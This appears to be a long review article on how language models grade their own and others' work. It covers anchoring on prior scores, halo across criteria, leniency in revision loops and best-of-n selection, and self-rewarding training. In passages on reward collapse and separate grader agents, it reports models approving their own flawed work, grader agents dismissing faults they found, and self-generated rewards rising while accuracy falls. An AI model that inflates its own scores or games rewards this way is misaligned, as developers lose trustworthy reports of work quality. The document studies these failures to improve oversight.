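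Bunching also limits the choice of pass mark. A developer who wants to accept only the 20 percent of answers in which Gemini is most confident can't, because even the highest possible pass mark, 100, accepts 68 percent of all answers. Scores bunched near the pass mark can cause large errors even if the average is almost right. In one configuration that Lyu and Thompson tested, GPT-OSS-120B scored responses only 0.12 points higher than the workers did on average, but its scores were less spread out and many fell near the pass mark of 7. It accepted 78.4 percent of the responses, while the workers accepted 61.1 percent.

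## How an earlier score pulls the next one

A judge's score can depend on numbers already in the conversation as well as on the work. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this kind of anchoring in people by spinning a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65, then asking participants to estimate what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Participants estimated 25 percent after a 10 and 45 percent after a 65, even though the number was irrelevant to the question. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they have seen and don't adjust far enough away from it.

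A language model may make the same error for a different reason. Two scores for the same piece of work tend to be close together in ordinary documents, so a model trained on such documents could learn to write a number near the earlier one. Researchers have measured the effect, but this explanation for it is only a guess.

In self-grading, an earlier number can reach the model in three ways:

- **Earlier rounds.** A revision loop leaves the last draft's score in the prompt when the model grades the new draft.
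- **Other criteria.** The model scores several criteria in one reply, so the score for coherence is in view when it scores fluency.
- **Scored examples.** The prompt includes a sample answer with its mark.

Most of the evidence comes from judges that graded other authors' text.

### A failing score from an earlier round

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues ran the largest test of how earlier rounds affect later scores. GPT-5.2 wrote 20 texts of moderate to good quality, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight other models scored them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

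Each judge saw the same text under three conditions. One prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. Another added a notice that the text was a revision. The third included the notice, an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 3.99. All the prior scores were therefore failing, as in a loop where only rejected drafts come back. The judges did not know the scores were random.

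The experiment used 100 calls for each combination of judge, text, condition and temperature setting, for a total of 192,000 calls, of which 185,271 produced a usable score. The table compares the prompt containing a prior score with the plain prompt.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share of passes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
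| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The drop was statistically reliable for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, although it was tiny for Llama 3.3 70B. The two increases in passes could be due to chance. Gemma's average fell a quarter as much as DeepSeek-R1's, but its pass rate fell more, perhaps because more of its scores were just above the pass mark.

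The effect also depended on the kind of text. Scores fell by about 0.3 points on average for summaries, creative writing and factual answers, but by only 0.05 for code reviews. This is mildly reassuring for coding agents, though five texts are a small sample.

### A pull or a penalty

Kapetanovic and colleagues found that prior scores of 1, 2, 3 and 3.9 had practically the same effect on GPT-4.1's scores. If judges are drawn towards the number, a prior score of 1 should lower their scores more than a prior score of 3.9. The test used one piece of creative writing, picked because the effect on it was strong. The average score was 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with a prior score. The probability that the score began with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 7 percent to almost 100 percent.

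Kapetanovic and colleagues call this a threshold-like response. It looks more like a fixed deduction for having failed before than a pull towards the earlier score. Llama 3.2 3B showed a weaker version of the same pattern, and the scores from two larger Llama models hardly changed.

On a summary about relativity, however, the score GPT-4.1 gave rose by 0.27 for every extra point in the prior score, which is what an ordinary pull would produce.

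The experiment also doesn't show that the prior score caused the whole drop, because the prompt containing that score differed from the revision notice in layout and attempt number. A version with the same layout and an irrelevant number would have separated these influences.

### Wrong labels from an earlier judge

Categories can have a similar effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues took 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for prohibited content. People had labelled each message compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older classifier had misclassified about half.

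GPT-4.1 re-examined the 222 messages that the classifier had mislabelled. It corrected 21.6 percent of them when it saw no earlier label. The rate was no lower, at 23.0 percent, when the prompt mentioned only that this was a repeat evaluation, but it fell to 11.3 percent when the prompt included the wrong label.

For the other 219 messages, the researchers supplied a wrong label that no classifier had given. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 percent. Of the 167 messages it had labelled correctly without the false label, it switched 17 to that label, which shows that an earlier verdict can cause new mistakes as well as preserve existing ones.

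### Reasoning and warnings

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two prompt changes on the relativity summary. In one, they told GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion step by step before scoring. In the other, they told it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata.

| Prompt | Score without metadata | Score with a prior score | Change | Rise per extra point in the prior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
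| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

Step-by-step analysis made the effect larger. With the warning, the score no longer varied with the size of the prior score, but it was still lower overall when a prior score was shown. The warning also raised scores both with and without a prior score, enough to bring the average above the pass mark even when one was shown. A developer who tested the warning only on prompts with prior scores would therefore conclude that it had worked.

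The warning worked better on messages that the classifier had labelled correctly. With the warning, GPT-4.1's accuracy on these was 74.4 percent whether or not a false label was present. On the mislabelled messages, GPT-4.1 still corrected fewer when it could see the wrong label (22.5 percent, against 29.7 percent when it couldn't). These tests covered one model, one summary and one set of messages, so a warning might still work elsewhere, but developers shouldn't assume it will.

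### Whether a high score pulls later ones up

A self-grading model often starts with a generous score, so an upward pull on later scores is more worrying than a downward one. The experiment with failing scores provides no evidence about upward pull.

Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, tested the effect of high and low earlier scores on three typed decision models, which return a choice or a score with probabilities but write no text. The models scored 4,500 edited headlines, chatbot replies and summaries. The prompt reported that an earlier automated judge had given the text the top score, the bottom score or some unspecified feedback. Favourable feedback raised scores in every combination of model and task. The unspecified feedback had the same format, so the effect of the feedback's content can be separated from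 the effect of the prompt's format. But these models are not chatbots, and they had neither written the texts nor given the earlier scores.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing self-grading in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, a study of confidence. They had Gemma 3 12B choose between two possible latitudes for a city and then answer again, sometimes after advice from a fictional second model. They either left the first answer in view or replaced it with "xx". Gemma changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent when it was visible. Showing the first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

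The model's reluctance to change its answer disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. Anchoring should occur regardless of who supplied the answer, so this effect is closer to commitment than to anchoring. In a revision loop that keeps the whole conversation, both could raise a score.

Opposing advice affected Gemma's confidence more than supporting advice did. It reduced confidence about 2.6 times as much as probability theory would justify, while supporting advice raised it by roughly the right amount. If the same holds for quality scores, a failing score from outside would shift the next score more than a passing one would.

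*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment which suggests that a judge's earlier score may have little influence on its next one. Six open-weight judges chose from a list of five score descriptions, and most favoured particular positions in the list. The researchers then showed each judge the score it had given with the list in its normal order and asked it to score the same text again with the list rearranged. If the judges had simply repeated their old scores, the preference for certain positions would have disappeared, but it shrank by only 6 percent on average.

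The evidence for an upward pull is therefore mixed. Praise from another judge raises scores, and seeing its own answer raises a model's confidence, but the one test that used judges' own scores found little effect. None of these studies had a model grade successive drafts of its own work while it could see a high first score.

### When the old score deserves some weight

An earlier score can be useful information. Kapetanovic and colleagues used random scores, which deserved no weight, but a judge that treated them as real evaluations had some reason to move its own scores towards them. The researchers note that earlier scores can help human raters whose individual judgments are noisy.

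Suppose two scores of the same work have independent random errors and no bias. The most accurate combination gives the old score this weight:

weight = error variance of new score ÷ (error variance of new score + error variance of old score)

If both scores are equally noisy, the weight is one half, and averaging them cuts the typical error by 29 percent.

Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, measured how much an accurate score helps a judge. Three models graded 98 health research papers from 1 to 4, with or without the rounded average of specialist reviewers' scores in the prompt. The supplied score improved accuracy in all seven settings they compared, by 6 to 20 percentage points. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, matched the specialists on 84 percent of papers with the score and 64 percent without it.

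The supplied score had rather little effect on the models' final score. When Preiss and Yang supplied each possible score in turn, the final score matched it only 31.9 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected if the supplied score had no effect. In the setting they examined most closely, supplying the correct score fixed only 69 of the 150 grades that had differed from the specialists'.

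A model's own score from the last round is much less useful than a specialist's score, because the model probably made some of the same errors both times. If the errors of two equally noisy scores correlate at .8, averaging the scores cuts the typical error by only 5 percent and does not reduce any leniency they share. In a revision loop, the old score is also for an earlier draft. A good revision should score higher, so giving weight to the old score hides part of the improvement.

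A developer who wants to use the old score can also combine it with a new one outside the prompt. The developer then knows how much weight the old score carries, which is unknown when the judge sees that score in the prompt.

### Scores for several criteria in one reply

When a model gives several scores in one reply, an earlier score can affect the next. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order. GPT-4's scores for coherence and consistency correlated at .979, while those of human experts correlated at .315.

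Some of that gap comes from range restriction in the human scores. The experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, which lowers the correlation. Even so, two different qualities are unlikely to share 96 percent of their variance, as their GPT-4 scores did.

Stureborg and colleagues also moved coherence to different places in the scoring order, this time with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rank correlation between the model's coherence scores and the experts' was .400 when coherence came first, .391 when it came second, .359 third and .368 fourth. This small decline is consistent with earlier scores interfering with later ones. The researchers advise developers to ask for one criterion per reply.

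Newer models are also sensitive to the order of the criteria. Xu and colleagues rotated the criteria in prompts that asked for four scores on a summary or six on a story. The order significantly affected scores in 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The largest effect was in Qwen3.5 9B, where moving one criterion changed that criterion's average score by 0.80 points on a five-point scale. A criterion's score typically differed by 0.2 to 0.5 points between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions, depending on the judge and the type of text.

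There is less evidence that separate replies make current judges more accurate. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) found that models tended to agree better with human assessors when they answered each criterion separately. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on about 5,000 judgments, with criteria scored both separately and together. Either way, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels on graded criteria, so scoring criteria separately did not remove the errors they shared.

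### Telling anchoring from halo

Halo can produce the same excess agreement between criteria, but it starts from an overall impression instead of a number. A judge that likes an essay may give it a 9 for style and a 9 for accuracy because of halo, or it may write the second 9 because the first is in view. The two are hard to separate because the good impression and the high first score usually occur together. Three experiments would give different results:

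| Experiment | If only halo is at work | If only anchoring is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Change the order of the criteria | Scores stay the same | Scores change |
| Score each criterion in its own conversation | Scores still agree too much | The excess agreement disappears |
| Replace the first score with another number | Later scores stay the same | Later scores move towards the new number |

The effects of order suggest that halo is not the only cause. But moving a criterion also changes its place in the instructions, which could affect its score even if the earlier scores had no influence. Scoring each criterion in a separate conversation halved the halo that Sunkavalli measured in essay scores, so halo and the pull of earlier scores may both have been present, although a judge may also read more carefully when it considers one criterion at a time. Of the three experiments, replacing the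 first score best isolates that score's effect because nothing else changes, but neither Stureborg and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tried it.

### A score attached to an example

A score given to a different piece of work can also pull the next one. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a judge for a financial advice assistant whose scores for unrelated answers shifted after the developers added one example of a 4-point answer. Some developers use this effect deliberately. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) uses a scored example to try to steady the judge's scale.

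Scored examples can correct the level of a model's scores without improving their order. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), a panel of five models graded 55 physics essays, and scored examples cut its average error from about 13 points to 3. The panel's rank correlation with the human marks was still only .03.

### Three rounds of revision

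An invented example shows what an old score can do to a revision loop. A model writes three drafts that deserve 4, 6.4 and 7.4 out of 10, and a draft needs a 7 to pass. The model grades accurately when no old score is in view. When it can see the last score, it gives that score a weight of 0.3, close to the 0.27 that GPT-4.1 showed on the relativity summary:

new score = 0.7 × deserved score + 0.3 × previous score

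| | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No old score in view | 4.0 | 6.4 | 7.4 (passes) |
| Old score in view | 4.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Old score in view, first draft wrongly given a 9 | 9.0 | 7.2 (passes) | – |
| Half a point off after any failed draft | 4.0 | 5.9 | 6.9 |

The third draft would pass without the old score, but the earlier 4 still lowers later scores and keeps the draft below the pass mark. If the model then resubmits that draft unchanged, it scores 7.2 and passes. The loop has run an extra round and recorded an improvement in identical text.

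In the third row, the first draft gets a 9, which is five points too high, but it fails an outside test and goes back for revision. That 9 then pulls the second draft's score above the pass mark, although the draft should score only 6.4. If the model is shown only the latest score each time, this kind of error shrinks, with 30 percent of it remaining in the second round and 9 percent in the third.

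The last row uses a fixed deduction instead of a pull, as in GPT-4.1's response to the piece of creative writing. The third draft still gets 6.9, but now another round doesn't help, because a draft that deserves 7.4 will fail every time. The loop accepts a draft only if it deserves at least 7.5.

Grading a revised draft doesn't require the previous round's score, so a developer can store the score in the software and leave it out of the grading prompt. The model that revises the draft may still need the comments from that round. Grading in a fresh context keeps the old score out only if the program doesn't copy it into the new prompt along with the draft.

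## What biased self-scores do to revision, selection and training

A revision loop can stop too early or too late because of an old score left in the prompt or an error in the newest score. Errors in self-scores also affect which of several answers a system keeps and what a model learns in training.

### Stopping at a pass mark

Suppose a model in a revision loop writes 100 drafts, 60 sound and 40 faulty. On a scale of 1 to 10 with a pass mark of 7, the sound drafts deserve a 7, 8 or 9 in equal numbers, and the faulty ones deserve a 3, 4, 5 or 6 in equal numbers.

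| Grader | Sound drafts passed | Faulty drafts passed | Faulty share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| Adds 1 point to every draft | 60 | 10 | 14% |
| Adds 2.5 points to faulty drafts only | 60 | 20 | 25% |

Both lenient graders give drafts an average of one point too many, so their mean scores are the same. But the one that is lenient only on bad work passes twice as many faulty drafts and is harder to correct. Raising the pass mark to 8 fully corrects the uniformly lenient grader, but the other grader still passes 10 faulty drafts and also rejects 20 sound ones. Models that grade code in the conversation where they wrote it resemble this second grader, since their failing patches gain the most points.

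The model retries only the drafts it rejects. If it keeps replacing a rejected draft until one passes, the final outputs will be faulty as often as passing drafts are. Even with the worst of the three graders, that is 25 percent of outputs, compared with 40 percent without grading.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this improvement the verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

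The gain is 40 points for the accurate grader, 26 for the uniformly lenient one and 15 for the one that is lenient on bad work. The gain is zero for any grader that passes good and bad work at the same rate, however strict or lenient it is.

Lu and colleagues measured the gain from having models check answers, using open models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. The models judged each answer correct or incorrect instead of scoring it. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked answers from other models in their family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. Models that solved more problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

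The strongest model families in the study, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing from checking their own solutions, possibly because they had already done so while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 percent of DeepSeek-R1's, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which did gain something from a separate check.

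The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of using a grader from another model family. A model that is right 90 percent of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points from any grader, while one that is right half the time can gain up to 50. When a strong model grades other families, many of the answers come from weaker models, which have more room to improve.

Gains also varied by task, and were larger for Sudoku, logic and mathematics than for questions of fact. Checking a Sudoku solution is much easier than finding one, but checking a fact requires about the same knowledge as stating it.

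### Ten rounds of revision

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an early study of revision loops, tested six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini. The models translated sentences, wrote texts that had to include certain words, and solved math problems. A revision replaced the previous version only if the model gave it a better score.

The study used two statistics. The first, bias, is the average of the self-score minus the true score. Xu and colleagues call this self-bias, but it includes general leniency, because they did not subtract the models' leniency towards other authors. The second, distance skewness, measures whether the errors are lopsided:

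distance skewness = 1 − (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ|) ÷ (sum of |xᵢ + xⱼ|)

Each *x* is the error in one score, and the sums run over every ordered pair of errors, including each error paired with itself. The result is 0 if the errors are symmetrical around zero and 1 if they all have the same nonzero value. Suppose a grader is one point too harsh on three drafts and three points too generous on a fourth. Its bias is 0, but its skewness is 1 − 24/36, or 0.33. Skewness can therefore reveal a grader that looks fair on average but occasionally gives a bad draft a very high score.

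To check the results for Yoruba-to-English translations, a graduate student scored 50 examples from before the first revision and 50 from after the tenth. Scores ran from −25 to 0, with one point off for a minor error and five for a major one.

| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Skewness before | Skewness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
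| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 | 0.46 | 0.77 |

The translations did not measurably improve according to human scores. They did become more fluent and easier to understand according to an automatic measure, so the models were improving the English without correcting the meaning.

The bias may have risen without the models becoming more lenient, because keeping a revision only when it scores higher also favours scores that are too high by chance. If an unbiased grader scores ten equally good drafts with random errors that have a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average.

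Self-grading did help with the writing task, where the model had to check for missing words, which are easier to notice than mistranslations. The share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's texts that included every required word rose from about 2 percent to 20 percent by around the fifth round, although the model's own estimate rose faster.

The translations also improved when Xu and colleagues replaced the models' own feedback with feedback from a program that had a correct translation. The program identified the errors and their severity but did not correct them. The models could therefore fix many errors that they had failed to find.

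### Finding the fault

More recent models have similar trouble. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 difficult problems in law, mathematics, the humanities and other fields. Each problem had a checklist of about ten requirements, and GPT-4.1 checked whether each answer met them all. The models had five turns to answer and revise, but could stop early if they judged that no more revision was needed, which is equivalent to giving their own answer a passing score.

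The share of fully correct answers changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 percentage points over the five turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, but rose only from 29.5 to 31.3 percent. Law was a partial exception, with gains of 7.8 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most models stopped after three or four turns on average, even though most of their answers still had faults.

When Lee and colleagues showed the models the checklists, Gemini's share of fully correct answers reached 75.8 percent, and Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 4.7 to 48.2 percent. Some of that gain may come from hints in the checklists, many of which the researchers had produced from reference answers. Even so, the models could make many of the necessary changes once they had a list of what to check.

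Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models fail to correct errors because they lack the knowledge. Tsui placed the same error either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, then measured how often the model still reached the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's turn ÷ success rate with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message but only 28 in its own turn has a blind spot of 65 percent, the relative drop from 80 to 28. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models without reasoning and was 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own turn than with errors in the user's message.

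Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, because ordinary examples of good answers rarely show an author noticing a mistake and correcting it. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76 percent.

These figures come from errors that Tsui inserted or took from other models. When Tsui took errors that the models themselves had made and not fixed, and put them in the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. A fresh context may therefore leave most of a model's own errors uncorrected. It might help somewhat more with self-grading, since a grader can lower a score without knowing the right answer.

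*Hard2Verify* (2025) distinguishes two ways that models miss errors when grading difficult mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught errors least often when it had written the solution itself. Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly everything as correct, whichever model had written it. A different grader could help catch the errors in Gemini's solutions, but Claude Sonnet 4 would be a poor choice.

### Choosing among several attempts

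A selection system keeps the highest-scoring of several answers and has no pass mark, so uniform leniency doesn't change which answer it keeps unless several scores reach the top of the scale and tie.

When scores tie, the software has to choose by a rule unrelated to quality, such as keeping the first answer. The answers come in no meaningful order, so the choice is effectively random. Suppose three of eight answers are right. If all eight get a 10, the chance of choosing a right one is 3 in 8, the same as without any grading. If only the three right answers and three of the wrong ones get a 10, the chance is 1 in 2.

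Generating more answers does not solve this problem. Suppose 40 percent of a model's answers are right, and it gives the top score to 80 percent of the right ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. About 57 percent of the top-scored answers are then right (0.32 ÷ 0.56), so picking one of these at random gives a right answer about 57 percent of the time, whether the model writes 20 answers or 2,000.

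Even without ties, errors in the scores reduce the benefit of selection. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives a simple formula, which a simulation confirmed:

gain from selection = correlation between score and quality × gain with a perfect grader

When self-scores correlate .5 with quality, choosing the highest-scored of 16 answers improves quality by 0.88 standard deviations. A perfect grader would achieve 1.03 with four answers. The formula assumes that scores and quality follow bell curves, so it doesn't cover ceiling effects. The correlation also has to hold among answers to the same problem. A model that scores easy problems high and hard ones low may have a good overall correlation but still be unable to choose among its attempts at any one problem.

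Selection also makes the winning score less trustworthy. Xu and colleagues had three open models choose the best of up to 32 of their own translations. Without selection, Llama 2 7B overrated its translations by 8.75 points on a 25-point scale. The excess rose to 14.1 points when it chose from four translations and 20.9 when it chose from 32. A developer who needs to know how good the chosen answer is should score it again. Rescoring removes the luck that helped the answer win, but not errors that the model makes every time.

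### Self-scores as rewards

In training, a self-score affects not only which answer a user sees but also how the model will answer and grade in future. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Llama 2 70B on its own scores in a loop:

1. The model writes four responses to a new prompt.
2. It scores each response out of 5 three times, and the software averages the scores.
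3. The software pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, or discards the prompt if they tie.
4. Training makes the better response in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely, and the updated model starts again.

The model first learned from human examples how to answer requests and grade responses. Two rounds of training on its own scores then raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, from 9.9 to 20.4 percent. When it scored pairs of other responses, its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7 to 81.7 percent. Human evaluators also preferred the later models in blind comparisons, but these evaluators were the researchers themselves.

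The loop compares responses to the same prompt, so general leniency cancels out if it raises every score by the same amount. Ties only reduce the amount of usable data. But a preference for a certain style can still change which response wins. Average response length more than doubled over the two rounds, which may have raised the model's win rate. The model improved little in mathematics and logic.

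*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added training for the grader. Llama 3 8B compared pairs of its own judgments of the same response and was then trained towards the ones it picked. It picked the judgment that gave the higher score 63 percent of the time at first, and 98 percent of the time after one round of training.

Over two rounds of training on these preferences, the average score the model gave to responses to a fixed set of prompts rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The original model had written all the responses, so the rise can't be due to better responses. The model had become a more lenient grader because it was also judging its own grading.

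Yet the win rate of the model's responses rose from 22.9 to 39.4 percent after four rounds. A version without the extra grader training reached 35.5 percent. The researchers averaged up to 11 judgments per response, which broke many ties. The model also began to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, though the instructions called for whole numbers. It could therefore still distinguish between responses near the top of the scale, but the researchers report that the crowding there made further improvement hard to detect.

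### When the reward stops varying

Crowded scores cause a more direct problem in group-relative training, a common type of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the software compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the result is called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

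Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in a group gets a 9, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. That group's rewards then contribute nothing to the gradient, which determines how training changes the model. If a model gives 95 percent of its answers the top score, and the scores are independent, 66 percent of groups of eight will contain only top scores.

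Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the advantages, and neither does halving all the differences between rewards, because the standard deviation also halves. The harm comes from ties and noise. Rewards of 9, 9, 9 and 10 produce the same advantages as 2, 2, 2 and 10, which are −0.58 for the first three answers and +1.73 for the last. If the 10 in the first set is a random fluctuation, training gives it as much weight as a real difference of eight points. Some versions of the method don't divide by the standard deviation, so small differences have less influence in them.

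### Rewards with an outside check

Later research has tried to make self-generated rewards more reliable. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weak results in mathematics by having the model judge individual steps of its reasoning. Other studies don't use a written score, so their results are only indirect evidence about numeric self-grading. In the theoretical study *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), for example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its own response.

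Rewards based on a model's confidence can reinforce its mistakes. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found that models over-rewarded wrong answers they were confident in, and that training then made those answers more likely. Combining rewards from several different models improved results by 6.2 percent over the best method based on self-generated rewards, and came within 3.6 percent of training with answers that a program could check.

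*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes a large study of long training runs in which every self-generated reward eventually led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one run, which treated the model's majority answer as correct, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps. The reward itself kept rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought that training was going well.

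A limited amount of outside checking can prevent much of this damage. In one study covered by the review, providing correct answers for 20 percent of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose those problems carefully instead of at random. In another, a proof checker tested the majority answers, and models trained this way did almost as well as those trained with the correct answers (an average of 35.40 against 35.56 in one comparison). Shao and colleagues applied a similar principle to self-grading, using a separate verifier to set the reward for a model's assessment of its own proof.

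### A separate grading agent

Developers can also use a separate agent to grade finished work. *QED* (2026), which describes a system that writes mathematical proofs, reports that a model which wrote and checked a proof in the same session tended to accept its own flawed arguments. A separate call to the same model still often missed subtle flaws, so the system uses a more independent verification stage. This fits the finding by Lu and colleagues that models accept more wrong answers from a model whose solutions resemble their own.

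Anthropic published a first-hand account of the same problem in web design and programming. Its author, whom InfoQ (2026) identifies as Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead at the company, found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where no test could settle whether the work was good. Rajasekaran gave the grading to a second Claude agent, which used the finished page or program in a browser before scoring it. In the programming system, work that fell below the threshold on any one criterion went back for revision.

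The second agent was lenient too. In early runs it found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tested programs superficially. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for judgments that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. The grading became reasonable after several rounds of this. Making a separate grader stricter was still much easier than making the agent that wrote the work critical of it.

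In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 built a program for making video games. Working alone, it produced a game that did not respond to the controls. The full system produced one that Rajasekaran could play, but cost more than 20 times as much. Because the full system also included a planning agent, the improvement can't be attributed to the grader alone. In a later test with a music program, however, the grader found specific faults that the program's author had missed, including a recording button that didn't record.

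After switching to Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran moved the grading to the end of the run, with further rounds where needed. The separate grader had become an unnecessary expense for tasks that the new model could do reliably alone, but it was still useful for the parts of a project at the limit of the model's abilities.

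## Warnings, rubrics and graded examples as rater training

Rajasekaran made the separate grader stricter by rewriting its instructions. Employers have tried to improve supervisors' ratings in similar ways since at least the 1950s. They warn raters about common errors, give them scales that describe each grade, or have them practise on examples with agreed scores. The closest equivalents for a language model are adding an instruction to be strict, a detailed rubric, or a few graded examples to the prompt.

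### Warning people about their errors

Rater error training teaches people to recognize leniency, halo and range restriction in their own ratings. Typically, a trainer defines the errors, shows charts of ratings that are too high or too tightly bunched, and tells trainees to spread out their own ratings. Some programmes are just a short lecture, while in others trainees rate people on video and compare the distributions of their ratings.

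Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, reviewed many rater training programmes. Several reduced leniency or halo, at least by the usual statistics, but few researchers had checked whether the ratings became more accurate. Bernardin and Pence (1980) did check, and found that trained raters showed less leniency and halo but were also less accurate. The trainees seemed to have learned to give lower and more varied ratings regardless of what they had observed.

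A rating error differs from an inaccurate rating. Raczynski (2014), in a dissertation on training essay raters, explains that inaccuracy is a mismatch with an expert's score for the same work, whereas researchers usually detect errors such as severity by comparing raters with each other. Such errors are therefore only indirect evidence of poor rating.

Measuring raters' accuracy requires a reference score. In Borman's *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1977), 14 experts rated videos of people performing two jobs, and their average ratings served as the "true scores". The experts agreed closely (a median intraclass correlation of .97, where 1 is perfect). Borman then had 146 students rate the same videos. According to Pulakos, the students' accuracy was only weakly related to any of the classic errors, and students who showed more halo tended to be slightly more accurate.

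Three other studies with true scores also found only a weak relation between halo and accuracy. Across all four studies, the two shared a median of 8 percent of their variance (a correlation of about .28), and ratings with more halo tended to be more accurate. That would make sense if people who are good at one part of a job are often good at the others, so that ratings that agree across parts of the job are often right.

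The relationship between leniency and accuracy is weak partly because of how Borman measured accuracy. Borman's measure, differential accuracy, is the correlation between a rater's scores for several people and those people's true scores on the same quality. Uniform leniency doesn't change a correlation, so a very lenient rater can be perfectly accurate by this measure. Leniency does affect another common measure, the average distance from the true scores.

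Pulakos used both measures in an experiment with 108 people, who received error training, accuracy training, both or neither. The accuracy training taught them what behaviour to look for under each heading of the rating form and how good each kind of behaviour was. It made ratings more accurate and less lenient. Error training reduced halo but had no effect on leniency or accuracy. People who received both kinds of training were less accurate than those who received only accuracy training, perhaps because the warnings in error training drew their attention away from the work and towards the ratings they were giving.

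In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, a study of 123 students, Borman (1979) also found that training reduced halo but did not improve accuracy. The training came from a programme that had reduced rating errors before, and its effect on halo was uneven across the two jobs the students rated.

### Telling a model to be strict

The counterpart for a model is a sentence such as "be strict" or "use the whole scale". Simple arithmetic shows how such a sentence could remove an error and still make the scores less accurate. The mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the model's scores and the reference scores, has this form:

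mean squared error = (difference in means)² + s² + t² − 2rst

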